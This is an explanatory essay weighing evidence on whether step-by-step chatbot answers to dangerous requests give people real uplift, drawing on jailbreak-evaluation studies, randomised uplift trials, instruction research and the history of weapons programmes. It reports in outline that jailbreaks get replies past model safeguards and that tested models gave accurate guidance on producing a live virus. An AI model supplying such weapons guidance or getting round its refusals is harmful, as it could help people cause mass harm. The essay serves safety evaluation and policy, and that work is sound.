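# Do step-by-step AI answers to dangerous questions make people more able to cause harm?

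## What is a procedural answer, and what would count as uplift?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain how to do many things, some of them dangerous. Developers train the models to decline all or part of a dangerous request, which researchers call refusal. Many developers also add a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. To check these defences, testers send a model harmful requests and grade the replies. Many tests count it as a serious failure when the model replies with ordered steps. Whether those steps make anyone more able to do what they describe is a separate and much less settled question.

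*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sampled 807 pairs of request and reply from five widely used test sets and found that about 40% of the replies were ordered procedures. A numbered list can look like a transfer of capability even when the steps don't work or the reader can't carry them out, just as someone who has never separated an egg can copy out a soufflé recipe perfectly. Each list that gets past a model's safeguards is a real loss if such lists give people new abilities. But if they mostly don't, developers are misdirecting their effort and turning away students and safety officers in the process.

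### Format, correctness, use and harm

A procedural answer gives ordered steps for someone to carry out, whether or not the steps are correct. The definition concerns only format, so anyone can apply it quickly without knowing the subject.

Correctness takes more work to judge. An answer has operational validity if its steps are correct, complete and in an order that would work. Wu and colleagues give the harmless example of software configuration instructions that tell the user to run a command before installing the package it needs. Each line looks sensible, but the instructions don't work. They count a harmful answer as working only if it is relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, ordered so that each step follows the ones it depends on, and complete enough to act on. They place this criterion at the strict end of a range, with the loose end counting any reply that isn't a refusal.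 They want to keep both, which is reasonable because a model that tries to help with something terrible and gets it wrong has still broken its developer's policy.

A correct procedure leads to harm only if someone is able and willing to follow it, gets the materials, and finishes before anyone intervenes. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) ties the risk to the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratory tools, as well as to what the AI can do.

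People use evidence about one of these levels to draw conclusions about another. Some read a confident list of steps and conclude that the model has made somebody more able to cause harm. Others see that no attack has followed and conclude that the lists are harmless, though perhaps hardly anyone tried.

### Know-how on and off the page

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on, such as a formula or a parts list. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term, and riding a bicycle is a common example. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on biological research that could be used for good or harm, scientists pick up tacit skills by doing the work and working in teams, and cannot get them simply by reading journal papers.

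The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, and these differences complicate the argument about AI. Relational tacit knowledge, according to the summary of his book at Chicago Reference, is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do but nobody can describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the living rules of a language do.

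A bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s shows why the division matters. The engineers could not get the kneading right, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Nobody had told the engineers about the twist, and once she did, they could build it into the machine. A language model could in principle supply this kind of relational know-how, if somebody had written it down or the model could work it out from a user's description of a failure. It is harder to see how text could give someone manual skill.

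Sources disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that biological weapons programmes struggled mainly to build up tacit knowledge and fit the pieces of a project together, rather than to get access to technology. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) counters that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and create false confidence. Both sides argue largely from historical cases.

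The barrier should be highest for a novice, meaning a person with little or no practical experience of the task.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model over what the same person could achieve with other available sources, such as search engines, textbooks, videos and forums. If a library book would have helped the person just as much, the uplift is zero, however alarming the answer looks. An unremarkable reply could provide a lot of uplift if it clears up the one thing the person was stuck on. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and points out that observing a model produce harmful output does not measure uplift.

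*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects other definitions of "uplift". The research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for the change between one model version and the next. The paper avoids the term where possible because the word presupposes that the effect is positive. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies find no gain. The complaint is fair, since a study may also find that the model made people perform worse.

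Uplift can't be measured directly in one person, because nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, once with the model and once without. Researchers instead run randomised trials, in which they randomly assign volunteers to a group that has the AI model or a control group that works without it, usually with ordinary internet search. Random assignment spreads talent and patience roughly evenly across the groups, so if one group does better by more than luck would explain, access to the model is the likely cause. Two cheaper kinds of test don't permit that inference. A benchmark scores a model's answers to fixed questions, with no human user involved. In red-teaming, testers try to draw bad behaviour out of a model, which shows what it can be made to produce but not what a typical user would gain.

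Trials can also mismeasure uplift, often because of problems with the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants may use a chatbot after hours. Either would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Some participants in the AI group barely use the model, so the usual comparison measures the effect of offering AI rather than of using it. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore asks that a claim name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and the comparison, which many informal claims about uplift leave out.

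The trials also differ in what they count as success. In a paper trial, researchers score written plans or answers that nobody carries out. In a wet-lab trial, participants handle real biological or chemical materials, and the result passes or fails a test.

In a paper trial by Gupta and colleagues, 527 participants with little or no scientific training made plans using a search engine, a model that Amazon had not yet released, or each in turn. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which tools had been used. The researchers also ran a simple keyword check on the conversations, looking for instruction words such as "steps" and "procedure" together with technical vocabulary. In each of the four weapons fields, at least 96% of the plans made with the model came from conversations containing such instructions. Yet the model produced what the researchers call material uplift only in the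 radiological field. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically reliable, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. This is a demanding standard, so missing it in the other three fields does not mean there was no gain. Still, getting instructions did not by itself predict a material gain over a search engine.

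*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public wet-lab trial, with 153 novices over eight weeks. In a paper trial, experts score written plans by guessing what would happen if someone tried them, so even a precise result may not reflect what people could actually do. Wet-lab trials measure real performance, but only on harmless stand-in tasks, typically in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. Comparing uplift figures directly across written, computer-based and wet-lab studies causes a good deal of confusion, and Chan and colleagues advise against it.

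### Two ways to state a gain

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The absolute difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The same answer can seem to provide much more uplift by one measure than by the other.

Someone repairing a dead 1950s radio has to find a replacement for a discontinued part, trace the fault, remove the old part, solder in the new one and tune the radio. Suppose each of these five stages has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a chatbot's procedural answer raises the chance of success to 90% for two stages, tracing the fault and tuning the radio, the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10.1%. That is a risk ratio of 3.24 and a gain of 7 percentage points.

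Next suppose the chance of finding the obsolete part is only 5%, and the answer doesn't improve it. The chance of success now rises by only 0.7 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.0%. The ratio is still 3.24, because each of the two stages the answer improves multiplies the total by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the stages it doesn't change cancel out.

| Who is trying, and what the answer changes | Without the answer | With it | Risk ratio | Gain in points |
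|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, all stages 50%; two rise to 90% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 3.24 | 7.0 |
| Novice, finding the part 5%, the rest 50%; two others rise to 90% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.24 | 0.7 |
| The same novice; finding the part rises to 50% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 10 | 2.8 |
| Skilled restorer, all stages 90%; two rise to 99% | 59.0% | 71.4% | 1.21 | 12.4 |

Finding the part is the bottleneck, the stage of a project at which most attempts fail. Even with perfect help on the other four stages, the novice would have at most a 5% chance of success. Moderate help with the bottleneck alone raises the chance of success more than excellent help with two other stages. A long, accurate and well-organised answer can therefore provide little uplift if it covers only the other stages.

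The skilled restorer's ratio is only 1.21, but the absolute gain is larger than any of the novice's. Chan and colleagues expect a similar pattern for states and other well-resourced groups, with less relative uplift because they start from a high level, but possibly more absolute significance. To estimate harm, we need the absolute difference multiplied by the number of people who try. Over a thousand attempts, the answer produces 70 extra working radios in the table's first row and 7 in its second.

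Low success rates also make trials hard to interpret. At the rates in the first row, a trial with 75 people in each group would have about two successes without the answer and eight with it. At the rates in the second row, more than a third of such trials would have no successes in either group, and the researchers would report no difference even though the answer had more than tripled everyone's chances.

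The calculations above assume that the stages are independent, but real projects break that assumption. People can try again, so someone with a 5% chance of finding the part on any given day has about a 64% chance of finding it within twenty days, with no help from a chatbot. Retries cost money, though, and in a criminal project they risk drawing attention. Stages also depend on one another, since a clumsy repair early on can spoil everything after it. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts and opened some tasks only to people who had passed an earlier one, so multiplying five averages would not reproduce their results.

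A bad step can cancel the benefit of good ones. If an answer raises the chance of success to 90% at two stages but misleads the reader at a third, cutting the chance there from 50% to 15%, the overall chance of success is 3.0%, slightly lower than with no answer.

The largest omission is probably differences in skill. If half of all beginners have a 90% chance at every stage and the other half have 10%, the average chance at each stage is still 50%, as in the first row of the table. But 29.5% of beginners finish the radio, not 3.1%, and almost all of them come from the more skilled half.

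## Do numbered steps help people carry out an unfamiliar task?

Turning an answer into steps usually changes its content as well as its layout, because the writer has to choose an order, cut the background and turn descriptions into commands. Few researchers have tested the effect of layout alone by presenting the same information in different formats. Most research on instructions concerns ordinary tasks, such as tying knots or programming a video recorder, and it usually compares instructions that differ in content too.

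Psychologists who study instructions distinguish procedural instructions, which list what to do, from principles, which explain the rules behind a task, and examples, which show one instance of it. They also distinguish three outcomes. First performance is how well people do with the instructions in front of them, learning is how well they do the same task later without them, and transfer is how well they do a different task. Studies usually find that detailed steps closely matched to the task help most on the first attempt, while more general instructions, which force people to work something out, do more for learning and transfer.

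Someone who only needs to do a task once, and gets it right early, can ignore learning and transfer. Someone working on a long project needs both, because they will have to repeat stages and will run into situations that the steps don't cover.

### First attempts and later ones

In *Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks*, Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone (2007) had 80 students tie two macramé knots. All could see pictures of the finished work and a partly unravelled knot while tying. One group also studied illustrated steps before starting, another had the steps throughout, a third got them only after struggling for three and a half minutes, and a fourth never got them.

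Students who had the steps from the beginning tied the square knot faster than those who never got them, but the two groups' times on the pretzel knot did not reliably differ. The researchers subtracted the time students spent reading, which makes the steps look more helpful. A week later everyone tied the knots again without the steps, and all four groups took about the same time.

For uplift, the success rate matters more than the speed. Only five of the 80 students failed to tie the square knot correctly. Even if all five were in the group without steps, three-quarters of that group tied it from the pictures alone. Steps can't add much when people can see how to make something by looking at the finished object, but with many things they can't.

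Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, varied how much of the instructions people saw at once without changing the wording. In their first experiment, 32 students worked through 14-step tasks on a simulated video recorder. For some tasks they read and carried out one step at a time, and for others they read three or four steps together and then carried them out from memory. They made about three times as many errors when they read several steps at a time. But when they later repeated the tasks without instructions, they were faster and made fewer errors on the ones they had learned that way.

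A follow-up with 80 people suggests why. In half of the training tasks, the simulator lit up the correct button, so people didn't have to work out what an instruction meant. For those tasks, reading several steps together gave no advantage later. Showing people exactly what to do gets them through a task but teaches them less about it. Duggan and Payne also added headings and connecting words to the text, which made no measurable difference to performance, although they admit the changes may have been too subtle.

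### Why steps help, and what they leave out

A list of steps saves the reader from having to work out a plan, but it doesn't help with manual skills such as driving a screw straight. Someone assembling a wardrobe in eight operations could in principle try them in 40,320 orders. Most of those orders are obviously wrong, so the real saving is much smaller, but the list removes the remaining guesswork about what comes next.

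Steps also tend to leave out the reason for an action, and people have trouble when an instruction looks odd. Catrambone and Wachman (1992), in *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, taught 61 students to delete text in an unfamiliar word processor. The instructions told them to type the last character of the unwanted text repeatedly until the text was highlighted. Deleting "telephone" takes three presses of the letter e, because the program jumps forward to the next e each time. Deleting "airplane" takes only one, as did the first word the students had to delete.

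Students given only the steps took an average of 80 seconds to delete that first word. Those who also got either an explanation of the program's search or a matching example took 31 seconds. But students given both took 76 seconds, perhaps because they tried to reconcile an explanation of repeated presses with an example that needed only one. The exact times are unreliable because each group had only about ten people. Every group had trouble with the next task, deleting a sentence, because people didn't realise that a full stop counted as a character. Neither the explanation nor the example helped with that. After a few more deletions, the average time in every group fell to about 9 to 12 seconds, so a little practice removed most of the difference between good and bad instructions.

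Instructions also often leave out what success looks like at each stage. Taatgen, Huss and colleagues ran three experiments on a complex aviation task and found that people performed better than with conventional instructions when they were told what had to be true before each action and what should be true after it. This probably matters more in a long procedure, because someone who can't tell that an early step has failed will carry on with the later ones.

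People can still make mistakes when they follow careful instructions written for the public. In *Ability to understand and correctly follow HIV self‐test kit instructions for use*, researchers watched 61 people in Malawi and Zambia use a home HIV test by following the manufacturer's 15 steps, which combined text and pictures. More than half did the test correctly and could interpret the result. But the researchers saw mistakes at every step, and some people had trouble opening the packet.

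Explaining the principle behind a task can help people handle new situations, though adding it to a procedure doesn't always help. Michelle Perry of the University of Michigan taught children a mathematical concept through either a procedure or a principle. Similar numbers learned it each way, but more of those taught the principle could apply it to new problems. When Perry taught other children the procedure and the principle together, the results were almost the same as with the procedure alone. Similarly, among private pilots, who already know how to land, those who reviewed the concepts behind landing handled unusual landings better than those who reviewed the procedure.

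Surgeons and pilots already know how to do every step on their checklists and use them to avoid forgetting one. Evidence that checklists prevent mistakes among professionals is therefore weak evidence that a list will enable a novice to complete an unfamiliar task.

### A physical task with a pass or fail result

Trials of tourniquets, the straps that stop severe bleeding from an arm or leg, come closer to the situation of a novice with written instructions. The task is physical, most of the volunteers have never done it, and success can be judged by whether the strap is in the right place and tight enough. *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets* (Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten trials in which 1,869 people without medical training applied tourniquets to dummies or artificial limbs. Success with the most widely used type varied greatly with the help people had.

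| Help given | Trials | Share who applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16% to 20% |
| Instructions during the attempt, such as a card or audio | 5 | 22% to 70% |
| Manufacturer's video, or a short web lesson | 2 | 50% and 75% |
| Formal course | 2 | 88% and 92% |

The rows come from different trials, with different dummies and volunteers, so comparisons between them are only rough. Trials that directly compared an aid with no aid are more reliable, and two of the three found a statistically significant gain. One of these, *Just-in-Time to Save Lives* by Goolsby, Branting and colleagues, tested an instruction card on 194 volunteers.

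The largest trial randomly assigned 465 football stadium employees to a course, an audio kit with diagrams, a flashcard or no instruction. The flashcard combined diagrams with text, according to NEJM, and the course included hands-on practice. *Training class for staff at Gillette Stadium* (2018), in the hospital newsletter BWH Bulletin, reports that 88% succeeded at the task after the course, compared with 16% with no instruction, while the flashcard and the audio kit produced only small gains. Three to nine months later, only about half of the participants could still do the task.

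Written instructions can help beginners with a short physical task, sometimes a lot, but they seem to be a poor substitute for practice with someone who can correct mistakes. These trials don't show whether the step-by-step format caused the gain, because people without a card lacked the information as well as the steps.

None of the trials compared video with text directly, so they provide little evidence about which works better. Video is clearly better at showing movements that are hard to describe, and beginners often prefer it, but the 50% success rate with the manufacturer's video falls within the range for cards and other aids. Pictures don't reliably improve instructions either. In *Structuring Information Interfaces for Procedural Learning*, Zacks and Tversky (2003) tested whether adding graphics and grouping steps around objects and their parts helped people with two assembly tasks,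 and found only partial support for these ideas.

### The same content in a different layout

A few studies keep the content roughly constant, but most of them measure understanding or memory. Five studies in the review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* found that people misread medicine labels more often when one line contained several instructions. Some got confused and others acted on only part of the line. Putting each instruction on its own line, much as a numbered list does, is a sensible remedy.

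Other researchers presented the same items from health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes as either a bulleted list or a paragraph. Readers remembered the items better from the list in three of five studies, but remembered the text around the list worse in two. If that holds for chatbot answers, readers may be more likely to forget a warning or condition outside the list.

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing performance, in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*. They asked 42 people to click coloured points on a screen according to a fixed strategy. Half had a flowchart, which required them to think of a possible click and then check whether the strategy allowed it. The other half had two sentences of instructions on which colours to click first, when to stop and which to click next. On average, the group with the ordered instructions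 followed the strategy in 85% of clicks and took 21 seconds a round, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for the flowchart group.

This is decent evidence that telling people what to do, in order, helps them more than giving them a rule for checking their own ideas. It isn't evidence for numbered lists, because the better instructions were two plain sentences. A paragraph that says "first do this, then do that" might work just as well as a list, and a safety test that looks for numbering would miss it. Flowcharts don't always do worse, either. In another experiment, people using written procedures to diagnose a fault in a system were most accurate with a flowchart, probably because diagnosis involves branches that a list doesn't have.

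No published trial seems to have given one group the steps for a hazardous task and another group the same information as prose, then measured what each could do. Trials of AI access don't isolate the effect of steps, because people in the AI group also get explanations, corrections and answers to follow-up questions, and any of these could be responsible for a gain. The weapons-planning trial by Gupta and colleagues can't separate these effects either, because almost everyone who used the model got steps.

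Studies of AI guidance for everyday physical tasks also don't isolate the effect of numbered steps. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people did each task unaided, with paper instructions, and with an AI agent, so the study compares whole kinds of help. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) is more tightly controlled, but its 24 participants all follow identical steps. Only the pictures differ, with some prepared in advance and others generated from the user's own workspace.

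The same control would work for layout. Researchers could take a harmless repair or laboratory task and write the same facts as numbered steps, as prose in the same order, and as prose in no particular order. Comparing how well people do the task with the first two versions would measure the effect of numbering, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of order.

### How far the results carry over

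Numbered steps probably also help people on their first attempt at a dangerous task, since danger doesn't make an ordered plan harder to follow than a disordered one. How much they help is much less certain. In most of these experiments, someone had checked the instructions, supplied the equipment and chosen a task that took minutes. Duggan and Payne's simulator beeped whenever a student pressed the wrong button. A person working alone on a long project may have none of these advantages, and may not discover an early mistake until the end.

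Becker and colleagues expect ordered instructions to have a bigger advantage in larger tasks, where checking each idea against a rule takes more effort. This is plausible for planning, but they did not test it. In a long physical project, the main obstacle may be something other than planning, as the obsolete part was for the radio.

Uplift is measured against what a person could find by searching, not against having no instructions. The format of a chatbot's numbered list can add something when the available sources are scattered or written for specialists, because the model selects and orders the material for the reader. In that case, most of the gain probably comes from the selecting and ordering, which the model has to get right.

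## What happened when people worked from written instructions?

Sociologists and historians have interviewed people who tried to build lasers or weapons from somebody else's documents, work that takes months or years. Nearly all of the builders had far more training than a novice, and many still failed or took much longer than they expected.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that traces the idea, Polanyi thought that scientists rely not only on written methods but also on know-how, habits and standards that they absorb from other scientists. Even school algebra depends on unwritten knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) points out that a teacher can write down the rules for solving an equation but could never finish listing the rules for using the letter x, such as the rule that it means the same in chalk as in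 print.

Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, much like the relational kind in Collins's later scheme. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, as it is for Collins. Communal tacit knowledge lies in how a team works together, so it is narrower than his collective kind. If the people in the historical cases lacked only the weak kind, those cases are much less reassuring than they look, because a better document or a chatbot might have supplied it.

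### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It wasn't expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five laboratories in North America.

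Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports and unpublished drafts, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff or students with them. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up.

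Often the people with a working laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the metal had to be cut very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that the episode wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a different British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One sentence saying that the shape could be rough would have solved the problem, but the people writing the instructions didn't know that yet.

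Scientists also held back information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which keeps information from visitors who don't know what to ask.

So the study is strong evidence about those early documents but weaker evidence about documents in general. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and when an American university laboratory set out to follow it, the staff first phoned the authors to check the measurements. Collins was still waiting to hear how that attempt turned out. He accepts that someone might one day build the laser from published sources, and that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire, and his later paper, *Tacit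 Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons programmes had bigger budgets than the laser laboratories, and some had very good documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied these programmes for a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, interviewing nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories and comparing the histories of national programmes.

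By early 1943 American physicists had the basic idea of the atomic bomb and much of the nuclear physics. The first plan for their laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because the engineering was far harder than the physicists had expected.

The countries that followed could learn from this work to different degrees.

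| Programme | Help with the design from an earlier programme | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 to 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, from a spy | 1945 to 1949 |
| Britain | A manual written from memory, and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 to 1952 |
| France | None known | 1955 to 1960 |
| China | Shredded but readable papers that Soviet advisers left behind | About 1955 to 1964 |

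The Soviet team tried to copy the American bomb exactly, but they still had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments, according to Yuli Khariton, who led the design work. He first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. The British also meant to copy the bomb, but each of their scientists had seen only part of the work at Los Alamos, and they knew what the finished bomb looked like but not how to make it. They eventually changed the design.

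These dates don't show that skill was the main obstacle. Britain had people who had done the work, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while the British had less money and struggled to get other departments to release skilled staff. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this makes it impossible to say how long the design work alone would have taken. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a list, which he calls incomplete, of what a country needs to build such a weapon, including money, processing plants, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

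The documents did help the Soviet team, giving it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped too. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who sees an older sibling riding a bicycle, which shows the child that persistence will pay off but not how to ride. The first test seems to have succeeded in every country in the table. A lack of tacit knowledge delayed well-funded states and raised their costs, but it didn't prevent them from succeeding.

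Pakistan may have had the most complete instructions. American officials said China gave it the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan then needed several years to master part of it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that a new recruit with a physics background takes five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook containing everything he knew and found that he couldn't. The designers had a motive for stressing tacit knowledge, because governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban is easier to justify if written knowledge and computer models are enough. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. A better objection is that most of the designers had worked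 only on advanced weapons, which leave little room for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they can't rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

Designing a weapon on paper is easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons tried to design one from unclassified sources, and succeeded. Nobody asked them to build it, and the history of national nuclear weapons programmes suggests that much work would have remained.

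### State biological weapons programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme provides the best evidence that documents don't transfer skill, because the recipients were professionals with equipment and official backing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former members of the American and Soviet programmes for her earlier work. Her Georgetown essay on tacit knowledge, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes two weapons that a Russian institute designed and sent to other sites for production.

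The production sites received extensive written procedures and samples, but their staff couldn't make either weapon until the original designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, making one of the weapons took five years. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in the local team's knowledge, but adapting the process to the site's equipment, staff and environment took another three years of experiments. The final weapon was different from the Russian original.

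Rivalry partly explains the laser builders' troubles, but it can't explain this delay, because both sites worked for the same government. The designers brought their tacit knowledge with them and the work still took years, so some of what the site needed was knowledge that nobody yet had. Written steps that are accurate in one laboratory can still need a lot of work in another.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses communal knowledge, which a team builds up over years of working together and no member fully has. Much of it disappears when the team breaks up. If that's right, even recruiting one of the original experts won't be enough to repeat the work. This claim is harder to test than the one about individual skill, because a team that breaks up usually loses its funding, equipment and managers at the same time.

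Poor management and secrecy also hampered bioweapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the same obstacles held back large state programmes, South Africa's smaller one and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse because it limits how far knowledge can spread within a group. Her 2014 book of the same name has separate chapters on organisation and management, and its chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure". Several of these programmes might have disappointed their governments even with highly skilled laboratory staff.

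Kathleen Vogel, who studied Soviet weapons and the scientists of a Kazakh facility, concluded in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge aren't enough to assess the threat or design specific policies. That seems right, because telling an official that know-how matters is not much use unless you can also say which know-how, who has it, and how long someone else would take to learn it.

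The Soviet case also involved production for an army. A state wants large amounts of a reliable weapon, but an individual might settle for much less.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a group without state backing. According to Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, the cult had perhaps a billion dollars and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It could also read the published scientific literature. Olvera describes an attack in which members sprayed what they believed was a dangerous microbe from a rooftop in Kameido, Tokyo, but nobody was harmed.

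Olvera attributes this to a lack of experience. The cult made mistakes at several stages, any one of which might have ruined the attack, and people who had done similar work would have noticed them. The specialists' general training didn't help them much with these tasks.

But the mistakes were of different kinds. The cult had started with a naturally harmless strain and had not managed to make it dangerous, so better handling at later stages could not have rescued the attack. Access to the right material was a bottleneck as well as skill. Some of the other errors look like gaps in weak tacit knowledge, because a knowledgeable adviser could have pointed them out in words. A good chatbot might be able to fill that role, so Aum is a less comforting example than it first appears.

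In a reply to Olvera's essay, a reader with laboratory experience said that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that other groups might not repeat its failure. The reader mentioned the Rajneeshee sect's 1984 attack in the United States, which was less ambitious and more successful. It's hard to say which group is typical when there are so few.

### The argument that the barrier is low

Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. They divide it into separate abilities, which they call "elements of success", and ask which of these a model could explain in words. The elements include obtaining materials as well as carrying out technical procedures. Brent and McKelvey also cite earlier efforts to write down how to construct pathogens, and people without formal training who succeeded at difficult technical work, such as a Norwegian terrorist who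 built a bomb.

Brent and McKelvey then questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus, as a test case, and found that the models gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. The conversations are good evidence of what the models could write, but they don't measure how much more able a person would be to cause harm with that guidance.

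Part of this dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this argument reduces tacit knowledge to a set of tips. She says that experts do some things unconsciously, so they can't explain them even when asked, and a newcomer learns them only by working beside the experts. Each description probably fits some skills. It is more useful to ask how long a beginner would take to acquire the particular skills that a harmful project needs.

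Jia and colleagues try to answer this question using their roughly sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They arrange skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
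| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

They think writers on tacit knowledge have mostly described expert judgement, and that grouping it with basic bench skills makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. As evidence that the basics can be learned, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Teenagers have done genetic experiments at home. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures can work even when done fairly clumsily.

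Most of this is convincing. Olvera stresses how hard it is to measure tiny amounts of liquid and reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts. At about a minute each, fifty attempts fit into an afternoon, so her example matches the estimates in the table fairly well. The degree and competition figures are less helpful because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and somebody to ask when things went wrong. A person working alone and in secret would learn more slowly, although the table allows for some of that.

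The estimates also fit the historical cases. The laser builders and the staff at Stepnogorsk already had basic skills. They got stuck on adapting a procedure and dealing with failures that nobody had documented, the two slowest skills to learn. Jia and colleagues' account of beginners is therefore compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of state programmes.

People still disagree about how much expert judgement someone needs to do serious harm. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is the most important claim in their essay and the hardest for outsiders to check, because a full public argument for it would have to describe the path. If they're right, we can learn little about the danger from individuals by studying the history of ambitious state programmes.

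Even then, AI might not make people much more able to cause harm. If a beginner can learn the basic skills in weeks from existing videos and courses, a model can't help much with those skills, and the danger was already greater than many people thought. A model would add more by helping people choose a feasible project, find scattered information or work out why something had failed.

### Do the old failures still apply?

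The handful of cases we know about aren't a random sample. Collins could interview everyone in a small and fairly open field, but nobody can do that with people who make weapons in secret. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and so are safety assessments of AI and biological weapons. Officials who have seen this evidence may have good reasons for more or less concern than the public record supports. Successful copying may also attract less study, because a laboratory that follows good instructions and gets the expected result gives a sociologist little to write about.

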